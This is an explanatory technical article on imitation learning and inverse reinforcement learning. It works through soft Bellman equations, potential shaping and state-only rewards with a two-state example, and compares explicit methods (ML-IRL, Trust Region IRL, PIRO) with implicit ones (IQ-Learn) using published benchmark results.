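# Implicit and Explicit Reward Learning in Imitation Learning, and the Recovery of State-Only Rewards

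## Demonstrations, rewards and soft-optimal policies

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert might be a person driving a car, or a controller that already makes a simulated robot walk. The recordings, called demonstrations, usually list the situations the expert met and the actions it took. The agent ultimately needs a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning *how* an expert solves a task from learning *why* the expert acts that way.

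Copying an expert's actions yields only a policy. A reward function represents why the expert acts that way, as a numerical score that the expert's behaviour tends to maximise. Some methods fit this function directly, while others fit something else and derive a reward from it with a short calculation. Researchers studying both kinds of method are often interested in rewards that depend only on the state and not on the action, because such rewards can stay correct when the effects of actions change.

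### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In imitation learning, the learner is not given the reward and learns from demonstrations instead.

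A small MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, L and R, illustrates most of the ideas. From either state, L always leads to A and R always leads to B. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, whichever action the agent takes. The discount factor is 0.5, and a run starts in A or B with equal probability. A policy that maximises only return always chooses R.

To compare an agent with an expert, it helps to summarise each by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

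ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this form, whose entries add up to 1/(1−γ). *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) multiplies it by 1−γ so that the entries add up to one. The choice only rescales the measure, and the numbers below leave the factor out. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its total over actions gives π(a|s), so each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The division is undefined in states the policy never reaches, but the policy's choices there have no effect. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's behaviour.

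Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and maximises the probability of those actions under the learned policy. In the two-state example, this amounts to counting how often the expert chose R in each state. Because the method ignores the dynamics, its errors can compound in larger problems. A small mistake takes the agent to a state the expert rarely visited, where it has little data and makes a bigger mistake. Ho and Ermon write that, for this reason, cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

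Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A reward ranks whole trajectories, so an agent trained on it has a reason to recover after a mistake. But the problem as stated has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed. Ruling out trivial solutions requires some model of the expert.

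### The soft Bellman equations

The most popular such model is maximum causal entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives in full. It assumes that the expert maximises return plus a bonus at each step equal to the entropy of the action distribution, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). This entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action in a state, and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. "Causal" means that each step's entropy is conditional only on information available to the agent at that step. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also reward randomness in the environment, which would bias the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

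The bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, which matters when the expert is human. Every action has a nonzero probability under the model, so every demonstration that the dynamics permit is possible.

Under this model the soft value V(s) is the expected discounted reward plus entropy from state s onwards. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity once the agent has committed to action a. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

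Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The soft Bellman equations replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with the log of a sum of exponentials. This form comes from choosing the action distribution in each state that maximises the expected Q-value plus entropy, Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. That expression equals log Σ exp Q(s,a) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the distribution proportional to exp Q. The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. The maximum is therefore log Σ exp Q(s,a), reached when π is proportional to exp Q. For γ below 1, the soft Bellman equations have exactly one solution.

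In the two-state example they can be solved by hand. Both states offer the same two exits, so their values differ only by the immediate reward: V(B) = V(A) + 1. Substituting this into the equation for A gives

V(A) = log(exp(0.5·V(A)) + exp(0.5·V(A) + 0.5)) = 0.5·V(A) + log(1 + e^0.5)

and therefore V(A) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5) = 1.948 and V(B) = 2.948. The rest follows by arithmetic.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | V | Q − V = log π | π |
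|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | A | 0 | 0.974 | 1.948 | −0.974 | 0.378 |
| A | R | B | 0 | 1.474 | 1.948 | −0.474 | 0.622 |
| B | L | A | 1 | 1.974 | 2.948 | −0.974 | 0.378 |
| B | R | B | 1 | 2.474 | 2.948 | −0.474 | 0.622 |

The expert moves to B with probability about 0.622 from either state. It makes 0.5 + 0.622 = 1.122 discounted visits to B, which is also its expected return. Its entropy is 0.663 per step, or 1.326 over a discounted run. The expected return and discounted entropy add up to 2.448, which is the average of V(A) and V(B), as it should be with a uniform start.

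### Potential shaping

Entropy disposes of the all-zero reward, which now predicts a coin toss in both states. It leaves another ambiguity in place. Take any function Φ of the state (the potential) and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this operation, potential shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is a telescoping sum. Along any trajectory the additions come to

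[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each positive term cancels against the next negative one, and the leftover γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as long as Φ is bounded. The agent has no influence over s₀, so every policy's return moves by the same amount. The entropy bonus does not involve the reward at all. The same argument works from any later state, so Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), and their difference, which fixes the soft-optimal policy, stays put.

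Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, when the dynamics are unknown, no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the policy that maximises return alone, but it does change the soft-optimal policy. With a reward of 2 in B, the probability of R rises from 0.622 to 0.731.

Setting Φ = V gives the shaped reward r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s). In the example, this reward is −0.474 for R and −0.974 for L in both states. The true reward there depends only on the state and the shaped reward only on the action, but both have the same soft-optimal policy, so no number of demonstrations from this MDP could distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that, under fixed dynamics, two rewards share a soft-optimal policy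 exactly when they differ by a potential term.

### The maximum-entropy game

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward by solving a game between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here E_expert[r] is the expert's expected return under the candidate reward, E_π[r] is the learner's, H(π) is the learner's discounted entropy, and ψ is the reward regulariser, a convex penalty on the reward. Ho and Ermon write the game with costs, which flips the signs of the returns; Garg and colleagues use the reward form. The inner minimisation finds the soft-optimal policy for the current r. The outer maximisation selects a reward under which the expert compares well even with that policy. Classic algorithms solve the game by dual ascent, alternating a full round of reinforcement learning with a small change to the reward.

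Without ψ, the value of the inner problem is at most −H(expert), because the learner could always copy the expert. It equals −H(expert) exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for r. In the example, this upper bound is −1.326. The true reward and log π both reach it, while the all-zero reward gives −1.386 and the doubled reward gives −1.382.

The regulariser ψ is needed mainly because demonstrations are finite. Ho and Ermon show that with a constant ψ, the resulting policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. If there are only a handful of recordings, the policy must then avoid every state and action missing from them. A non-constant ψ allows an approximate match. When any reward function is allowed, one can swap the maximum and minimum, and the game becomes a search for the policy that minimises a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus the policy's entropy.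 The choice of ψ determines the distance. In Garg and colleagues' work, a bound on the size of the reward corresponds to total variation distance, and a penalty on the squared reward corresponds to the χ²-divergence.

A regulariser can also break ties between rewards that explain the expert equally well, though not necessarily in favour of the true one. In the example, the expected squared reward over the expert's discounted run is 1.12 for the true reward and 1.00 for log π, so a penalty on this quantity would favour log π.

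### Why learn the reward at all

Ho and Ermon make a good case for scepticism about learning a cost function. The function explains the expert's behaviour but does not specify how the learner should act, and deriving actions from it can require reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Learning the function first seems wasteful if the goal is to act like the expert.

The main reply is that the world may change. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make the same point more cautiously in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training environment, while a reward can in principle transfer to new ones. Suppose someone rewires the example so that L leads to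 B and R leads to A. The cloned policy still chooses R with probability 0.622, so it mostly lands in A, and its expected return drops from 1.122 to 0.878. An agent that has the reward r(s) can retrain in the rewired environment, where it will choose L with probability 0.622 and again have an expected return of 1.122.

This only works with the right reward. An agent that trains on log π in the rewired environment still gets more for R than for L, and ends up where the clone did. This happens because log π contains the shaping term γV(s') − V(s) written as a function of s and a, which assumes that actions lead to their old destinations. If the agent instead computed the term from the two states, using the actual next state, the sum would still telescope after the rewiring, so shaping itself is not the problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement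 Learning*, call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them.

The other reason to recover a reward is to inspect it. Fu and colleagues mention inferring an agent's intentions as a use for IRL, and Ng and Russell wanted to use it to find out what reward a natural system optimises. A reader who sees r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1 learns that the expert wants to reach state B. Log π predicts every button press equally well, but a reader who sees it would wrongly conclude that the expert likes pressing R.

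### Explicit and implicit reward learning

Explicit reward learning fits a reward function with its own parameters and trains a policy to maximise it. In the example, an explicit learner could store one number for A and one for B, and adjust them until the soft-optimal policy chose R 62.2% of the time.

Implicit reward learning fits a Q-function, a policy or a discriminator (a classifier that distinguishes expert behaviour from the learner's), from which one can then compute a reward. For example, subtracting half the next state's value from each Q-value in the table gives 0 in both rows for A and 1 in both rows for B.

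Papers differ on which reward methods they call explicit or implicit. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) count adversarial methods, which compute the policy's reward from a discriminator's output, as explicit. Under the definitions above, an adversarial method is implicit if its discriminator contains no separate reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "implicit imitation" to mean learning from demonstrations that leave out the expert's actions.

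The term "state-only" describes two different things. A state-only reward is a function r(s) of the current state, with no dependence on the action or the next state. State-only demonstrations record the states the expert visited but not the actions it took, such as A, B, B, A in place of A, R, B, R, B, L, A. A learner can fit a state-only reward to demonstrations that include actions, and it can fit a reward on states and actions to demonstrations that omit them. In the two-state example, omitting the actions loses no information, since each next state identifies the action that led to it. Where two actions can lead to the same state, the learner has to infer the missing action or do without it.

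## Learning the reward as a separate function

An explicit learner finds the best policy for its current reward, measures how that policy's behaviour differs from the expert's, adjusts the reward to shrink the difference, and repeats. In the classic form of maximum causal entropy IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). A designer picks the features φ in advance, such as a robot's forward speed, and the algorithm learns the weights θ.

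### Dual ascent

If two policies have the same discounted feature totals, they have the same expected return for every choice of θ. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Usually many policies match, and maximum causal entropy IRL picks the one with the highest entropy. It handles the matching constraints by attaching a penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, to each feature. Gleave and Toyer show that for any fixed multipliers, the policy that maximises entropy plus penalties is the soft-optimal policy for a reward with those multipliers as its weights. Finding the right multipliers (the "dual problem") then amounts to finding the reward. Dual ascent does this in a loop:

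1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, which gives the policy π_θ.
2. Compute the discounted feature totals of π_θ and of the demonstrations.
3. Add to θ a small multiple of the expert's totals minus the learner's.

The same update comes out of maximum likelihood. Let ℓ(θ) be the expert's expected discounted log-probability under the learner's policy, E_expert[Σ γ^t log π_θ(a|s)]. The soft Bellman equations give log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Along the expert's trajectories the value terms telescope, as they did for potential shaping, and leave

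ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γ^t r_θ] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

This is the quantity that the reward player maximises in the maximum-entropy game, without the penalty ψ. Differentiating V_θ and unrolling it over time gives the learner's own discounted total of ∇r_θ, so

∇ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γ^t ∇r_θ] − E_π_θ[Σ γ^t ∇r_θ]

The policy also changes with θ, but the gradient has no term for this because small changes in the policy have no first-order effect on its value at an optimum. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is φ, and the gradient is the difference in step 3. The derivation doesn't require a linear reward, so r_θ can also be a neural network. It assumes that transitions in the demonstrations occur with the environment's true probabilities, which Gleave and Toyer point out is only approximately true of a finite dataset.

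### Leaving the action out

To learn a state-only reward, an explicit learner passes the state to r_θ and nothing else. The gradient becomes

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ_s [ρ_expert(s) − ρ_θ(s)] ∇r_θ(s)

where ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. Only features of the state are needed. The actions still matter in step 1, where the learner uses the dynamics to work out which actions lead to rewarding states. This is why the restriction costs an explicit learner so little. A Q-function without its action input could not rank actions at all, but here the reward has no ranking to do.

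In the two-state example, the reward is θ_A in A and θ_B in B, and both start at zero. The soft-optimal policy then chooses each action with probability 0.5 and makes 1 discounted visit to each state. The expert makes 0.878 discounted visits to A and 1.122 to B. The gradient is therefore −0.122 for θ_A and +0.122 for θ_B, and with a step size of 1 these become the new rewards. The learner now chooses R with probability 0.531, and ℓ rises from −1.386 to −1.360, compared with a maximum of −1.326. After 15 steps the rewards are −0.492 and 0.492, and they converge to −0.5 and 0.5. These limits equal the true reward minus a constant, which doesn't affect the policy here because every run has the same discounted length.

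If the same algorithm instead has four parameters, one for each state-action pair, it fits the expert equally well but learns a different reward. A shaping term adds the same amount to the expert's return and the learner's, so the gradient never moves the reward in a shaping direction. Starting from zero, the algorithm converges to the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that explain the expert. The last column of the table shows the result of swapping the effects of L and R and then retraining an agent on each reward.

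| Reward | A, L | A, R | B, L | B, R | Visits to B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.122 |
| Learned, state-only | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.122 |
| Learned, state and action | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.926 |

The unrestricted learner has given pressing R some of the credit for reaching B. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) recommends using states alone as the reward's inputs for transfer, and both states and actions for efficient imitation. Restricting the reward to states is still an assumption about the expert. If the expert also cares about how much force it uses, a function of position cannot express that preference.

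*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) builds the assumption into the objective by minimising a divergence between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits. Gradient descent raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the learner visits too rarely. The method needs no expert actions and works even from a hand-written target distribution over states. Unlike the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, it also needs no separate network to absorb shaping.

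### The cost of solving for the policy

Those 15 updates required solving the soft Bellman equations 15 times. This is fast with two states, but for a simulated robot, each solution takes a full run of deep reinforcement learning, and learning a reward might take hundreds of these runs.

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, ML-IRL, updates the reward without waiting for the policy to converge. At each iteration, it computes the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward, makes the new policy proportional to exp Q, and takes one gradient step on the reward, using one expert trajectory and one from the learner. The policy is always somewhat out of date, which biases the gradient. To keep the bias small, the reward has to change more slowly than the policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, after a number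 of steps proportional to 1/ε².

When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, ℓ is concave and every stationary point is a global optimum. This guarantee no longer holds with a neural network, so training can stop at a reward that explains the expert poorly. The convergence proof in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same limit. It guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point, unless the reward approximator is convex.

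### Trust Region IRL

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) keep the policy exactly optimal without solving a full reinforcement-learning problem each time. They move the policy only a short distance, then work out which reward it is optimal for.

Their objective is the learner's entropy minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its occupancy measure from the expert's. For very large β, the solution is the same as that of maximum causal entropy IRL. The reward at the solution is β log(ρ_expert/ρ_π), which suggests moving the current reward r_i part of the way towards the current value of that expression:

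r̃ = (1 − ε) r_i + ε β log(ρ_expert/ρ_i)

Diwan and colleagues call this a function-space update, because it changes the reward's values directly instead of taking a gradient step on its parameters. The algorithm then looks for a policy that maximises return plus entropy under the proposed reward r̃, while keeping its average divergence from the old policy π_i below a fixed bound. The policies that satisfy this bound form the trust region. The constraint's multiplier η is zero if the bound has no effect and grows as the bound tightens.

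For a given η, the new policy maximises

H(π) + E_π[r̃] − η KL(π‖π_i)

The divergence is −H(π) − E_π[log π_i], so this expression equals (1+η)H(π) + E_π[r̃ + η log π_i]. Dividing by 1+η turns it into an ordinary soft-optimal control problem with reward (r̃ + η log π_i)/(1+η). If π_i was soft-optimal for r_i, then log π_i is r_i plus a shaping term. Shaping does not affect the policy, so one can drop it, and what remains is

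r_{i+1} = r_i + (r̃ − r_i)/(1+η)

The policy that was not fully optimized for r̃ is therefore exactly soft-optimal for a reward updated in the same direction with a smaller step size, ε/(1+η) instead of ε. The algorithm starts with a reward of zero and a uniform policy, which is soft-optimal for that reward. After each update, it stores the corrected reward and repeats the process from there.

To check this in the two-state example, let the current reward in B be 1, the proposed reward in B be 2, and η = 1. The old policy chooses R with probability 0.622, and fully solving for the proposed reward would raise this to 0.731. The trust-region policy chooses R with probability 0.679, which is exactly the soft-optimal probability for a reward of 1.5.

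Diwan and colleagues also prove that the function-space update points in a direction that improves the dual objective, and they conclude that the objective improves at every iteration. This conclusion requires a small enough step, because a step in a good direction can still overshoot. They acknowledge elsewhere that larger values of ε can speed up training but compromise the guarantee. The loss in performance was modest in their tests. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.99 lowered the score on a simulated four-legged "Ant" from 1.02 to 0.95, where 1 is the expert's level.

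With neural networks, the exact result becomes an approximation in several places. The occupancy ratio has to come from a classifier that distinguishes expert samples from the learner's. The method is still explicit, because the classifier only updates a reward function that the algorithm stores separately. This stored reward would depend on every classifier trained, so the algorithm keeps the most recent ones, typically 80 to 120, and fits a single network to the older part of the reward. The main version also enforces the trust region in each state separately and uses the largest multiplier in the batch as η. Perhaps most importantly, the derivation requires π_i to be exactly optimal for r_i. A practical optimiser only gets close, and the error carries over into the next correction.

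The algebra does not depend on the reward's inputs, so classifiers that receive only states would produce a state-only reward. The fitted network can also take only states as input, though this introduces some fitting error.

#### Imitation results

Diwan and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. Five were standard locomotion benchmarks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the other three used a Go2 robot dog and a G1 humanoid walking or running. For most tasks, the demonstrations were 30 trajectories from a trained policy. The humanoid tasks used motion-capture recordings instead, with about 35 trajectories for walking and 9 for running. These recordings contained no actions, and the classifiers received pairs of successive states. Each method was tuned separately for each task and run with 20 random seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean, which is the average of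 the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the expert's.

| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Region IRL, strict trust region | 0.788 | 0.779–0.797 |
| Trust Region IRL, penalty with preset η | 0.629 | 0.579–0.680 |
| GAIL (Ho and Ermon's adversarial method) | 0.330 | 0.273–0.387 |
| LS-IQ (learns a Q-function) | 0.180 | 0.149–0.213 |
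| AIRL (Fu and colleagues' adversarial method) | 0.169 | 0.147–0.193 |
| AMP (adversarial, designed for motion capture) | 0.117 | 0.099–0.142 |
| NEAR (fits an energy function to expert data) | 0.099 | 0.082–0.118 |

The best score is 2.4 times GAIL's. The version with a preset η is closer to the theory but did badly on the humanoid. Versions without the reward correction performed poorly, as did a version of GAIL with the strict trust region, so the advantage does not come from cautious policy updates alone. The method also worked with a nearly perfect classifier, which typically makes GAIL fail.

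I would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of explicit against implicit methods.

 

The comparison leaves out ML-IRL, the closest explicit alternative. It includes LS-IQ, but LS-IQ relies on an optimiser that works poorly with the massively parallel simulation used for the other methods. Diwan and colleagues retuned LS-IQ for that setting, and they report that a slower version without parallel simulation reached about the same peak performance.

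The method uses about 7.6 GB of graphics memory on average, against 1.1 GB for GAIL, and trains more slowly. Diwan and colleagues warn that training can fail to converge if the trust region is too loose and can take prohibitively long if it is too tight. The method also does not remove the shaping ambiguity. In a small grid world where they could compute everything exactly, it recovered the expert's policy but recovered the reward only up to that ambiguity. When they trained new agents on the learned rewards, the results were better than with rewards from AIRL or NEAR.

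### Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit changes to the reward rather than to the policy. They derive their practical algorithm, PIRO, from an argument that the likelihood ℓ can be kept from decreasing.

The argument replaces ℓ(θ) with a simpler function, ℓ_old(θ), which keeps the policy fixed at π_old while the reward changes. The two functions have the same value and slope at the old parameters. Elsewhere ℓ_old is too optimistic, because the fixed policy earns less under the new reward than the best policy would. Chen and colleagues bound the error:

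ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − C · max|r_θ − r_old|

The constant C depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and the largest possible reward. Both sides are equal at the old parameters, so choosing the parameters that maximise the right-hand side cannot lower ℓ. This assumes an exactly optimal policy for each reward.

The bound is valid, but C is so large that an exact learner would never change the reward, which makes the guarantee that ℓ never falls trivial. With the policy fixed, changing rewards by at most δ can raise ℓ_old by at most 2δ/(1−γ), because the two occupancy measures differ by at most 2/(1−γ) in total. The penalty for the same change is Cδ, and the first term of C alone, 2|A|/(1−γ)² for |A| actions, is bigger than 2/(1−γ), so the right-hand side is highest when the reward does not change. In the two-state example, the first gradient direction gains 0.245 per unit of change,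 while C is about 210 for rewards of at most 1.

Chen and colleagues mention that the bound may peak at the old parameters, but treat this as outside the paper's scope. They tested the theoretical constant C on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where C is about 111,374. Training with this constant ended with a return of 19.1, compared with 313.6 with the adjustable penalty that PIRO uses instead.

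PIRO replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward changes more than a target amount and falls when it changes less. It also replaces the maximum difference with a smooth approximation computed on sampled data, and the exact policy with one trained by a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. The theorem covers none of these changes. It also requires a finite number of actions, so it does not apply to robots with continuous controls. In practice, PIRO is ML-IRL with an adaptive penalty on reward changes, and the evidence for it is empirical.

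Chen and colleagues compared it with twelve other methods, averaging the true return over five runs. They used one expert trajectory for most tasks and ten for the hand task.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 980 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 470 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 244 |
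| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | −1 |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −65 |

On the five locomotion tasks, ML-IRL comes close to the expert, and PIRO adds 1% to 18%. The brake seems to matter much more in the mazes, where every other method did badly. The f-IRL results are a reason for caution, because Ni and colleagues found that the method beat its competitors on most locomotion tasks, yet here it barely works on the same expert demonstrations. Chen and colleagues kept its original settings except for standardised batch sizes and training steps, so either those changes matter a great deal or the method is fragile. All these numbers measure the learner's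 policy, and a good policy does not prove that the learned reward is right.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues examined the learned reward itself. They gave PIRO's reward network only the state, changed nothing else in the algorithm, and trained it on a 7×7 grid where the true reward is minus the distance to a goal. The learned reward closely followed the true one across the grid.

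## Learning the reward through a Q-function or a policy

Explicit learning is slow because it has to solve the soft Bellman equations again for each new reward. A Q-function, however, gives both a policy and a reward by direct calculation, so inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn; Garg et al., 2021) searches over Q-functions instead of rewards.

### The inverse Bellman operator

For a fixed policy π, let V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. The inverse Bellman operator T^π turns a Q-function into a reward:

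(T^πQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')]

A search over Q-functions can replace a search over rewards only if every reward comes from exactly one Q-function. To prove this, write r, Q and log π as vectors with one entry per state-action pair. Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under the dynamics and π. The definition becomes r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π), and subtracting log π from both sides gives

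r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π)

The matrix I − γP^π has the inverse I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, which converges because γ is below 1. Each reward therefore has exactly one Q-function, Q = log π + (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π), so T^π is a bijection.

Many Q-functions give the same policy, so there is no such one-to-one match between Q-functions and policies. Adding any function c(s) to Q leaves the policy proportional to exp Q unchanged but adds c(s) − γE[c(s')] to the reward, which is potential shaping again, with Φ = −c.

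### From a game to a single objective

Putting T^πQ in place of r turns the maximum-entropy game into a game between a Q-function and a policy:

max over Q, min over π:  E_expert[T^πQ] − E_π[T^πQ] − H(π) − ψ(T^πQ)

The two middle terms simplify. On the learner's own trajectories, the expected reward plus entropy at each step is V^π(s) − γV^π(s'), and the discounted sum telescopes to E[V^π(s₀)]. Garg and colleagues also choose a penalty that depends only on the expert's data, ψ(r) = E_expert[r − φ(r)] for a concave function φ. The objective is then

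J(π,Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')])] − E[V^π(s₀)]

The best policy for a given Q has a closed form. As with the soft Bellman equations, V^π(s) equals log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the policy π_Q proportional to exp Q. Raising V^π lowers the second part of J, and it also lowers the first part as long as φ never decreases. The minimising policy is therefore the one with the highest V^π in every state, which is π_Q. Substituting it leaves a problem in Q alone:

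J*(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − E[V(s₀)],  with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

V is convex in Q, so the implied reward Q − γE[V(s')] is concave in Q, and applying a concave, nondecreasing φ keeps it concave. Every local maximum of J* is therefore a global maximum. As with explicit methods, this guarantee does not hold for a neural network, because J* is not generally concave in the network's weights.

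Garg and colleagues mostly use the χ² penalty, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. This φ stops increasing at x = 2α, which violates the assumption behind the closed form. They show that the closed form still holds because the optimal reward always lies where φ is increasing.

It helps to see what happens without a penalty, when φ(x) = x. The value terms telescope along the expert's trajectories too, so E[V(s₀)] equals E_expert[V(s) − γV(s')], and J* collapses to E_expert[Q − V] = E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)]. This is behavioural cloning. With the χ² penalty, the objective is

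J*(Q) = E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)] − (1/4α) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])²]

IQ-Learn in this form is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the size of the rewards that the Q-function implies. Cloning alone leaves c(s) arbitrary in every state. The penalty links each state's values to those of the states that follow it, which is the only way the dynamics enter the objective. When Garg and colleagues tested this on CartPole with one demonstration, training converged with γ at 0.99. Setting γ to 0, which removes the link, made training unstable, and the agent's returns fell sharply over time.

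### Offline, online and actor-critic versions

The offline version uses only the expert's transitions and maximises the last formula directly. The online version also lets the agent act. It estimates E[V(s₀)] by averaging V(s) − γV(s') over transitions, half from the demonstrations and half from the agent's experience.

Since that average equals E[V(s₀)] for the occupancy measure of any policy, the two versions have the same objective when all expectations are exact. They differ in practice because the agent's experience includes states missing from the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state task that lasts 100 steps. The single demonstration never enters one of the states, but an imitator enters it half the time and must know how to return. Behavioural cloning scored 54 on average and online IQ-Learn scored 100.

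For a robot with continuous controls, the sum in V becomes an integral that is usually intractable. The actor-critic version therefore trains a separate policy network and alternates between two updates:

1. With π fixed, change Q to increase J(π,Q).
2. With Q fixed, move π towards π_Q by increasing E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], as soft actor-critic does.

The method updates the policy with the soft actor-critic update, which always points towards π_Q, rather than with the gradient of J, which can point away from π_Q where φ is decreasing. The method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic implementation.

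After training, the reward for a transition is

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

Averaging Q(s,a) − γV(s') over next states gives r(s,a). This calculation needs a next state from the environment or from a model of it, while an explicit reward network needs only its inputs. If transitions are random, an estimate from a single next state is noisy, because a high-value next state lowers it and a low-value one raises it. This noise also affects training, since squaring the single-state estimate adds γ² times the variance of V(s') to the penalty, on average.

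In *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) get next states from a learned model. Their agent trains a compressed representation of states, a model of how actions change it, a Q-function and a policy, but no reward network. It plans by simulating short action sequences and computing rewards from the Q-function. Some of the game's instability evidently remained, even though the theory had removed the game. In some tasks, the Q-function became so good at separating expert data from the agent's that the policy failed to learn, so Li and colleagues penalized the Q-function's gradients to restore the balance.

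### Imitation results

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots with one demonstration per task. The table compares its returns with those of GAIL, DAC (a version of GAIL that reuses old experience) and ValueDICE (an earlier method that also learns a Q-function).

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
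| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
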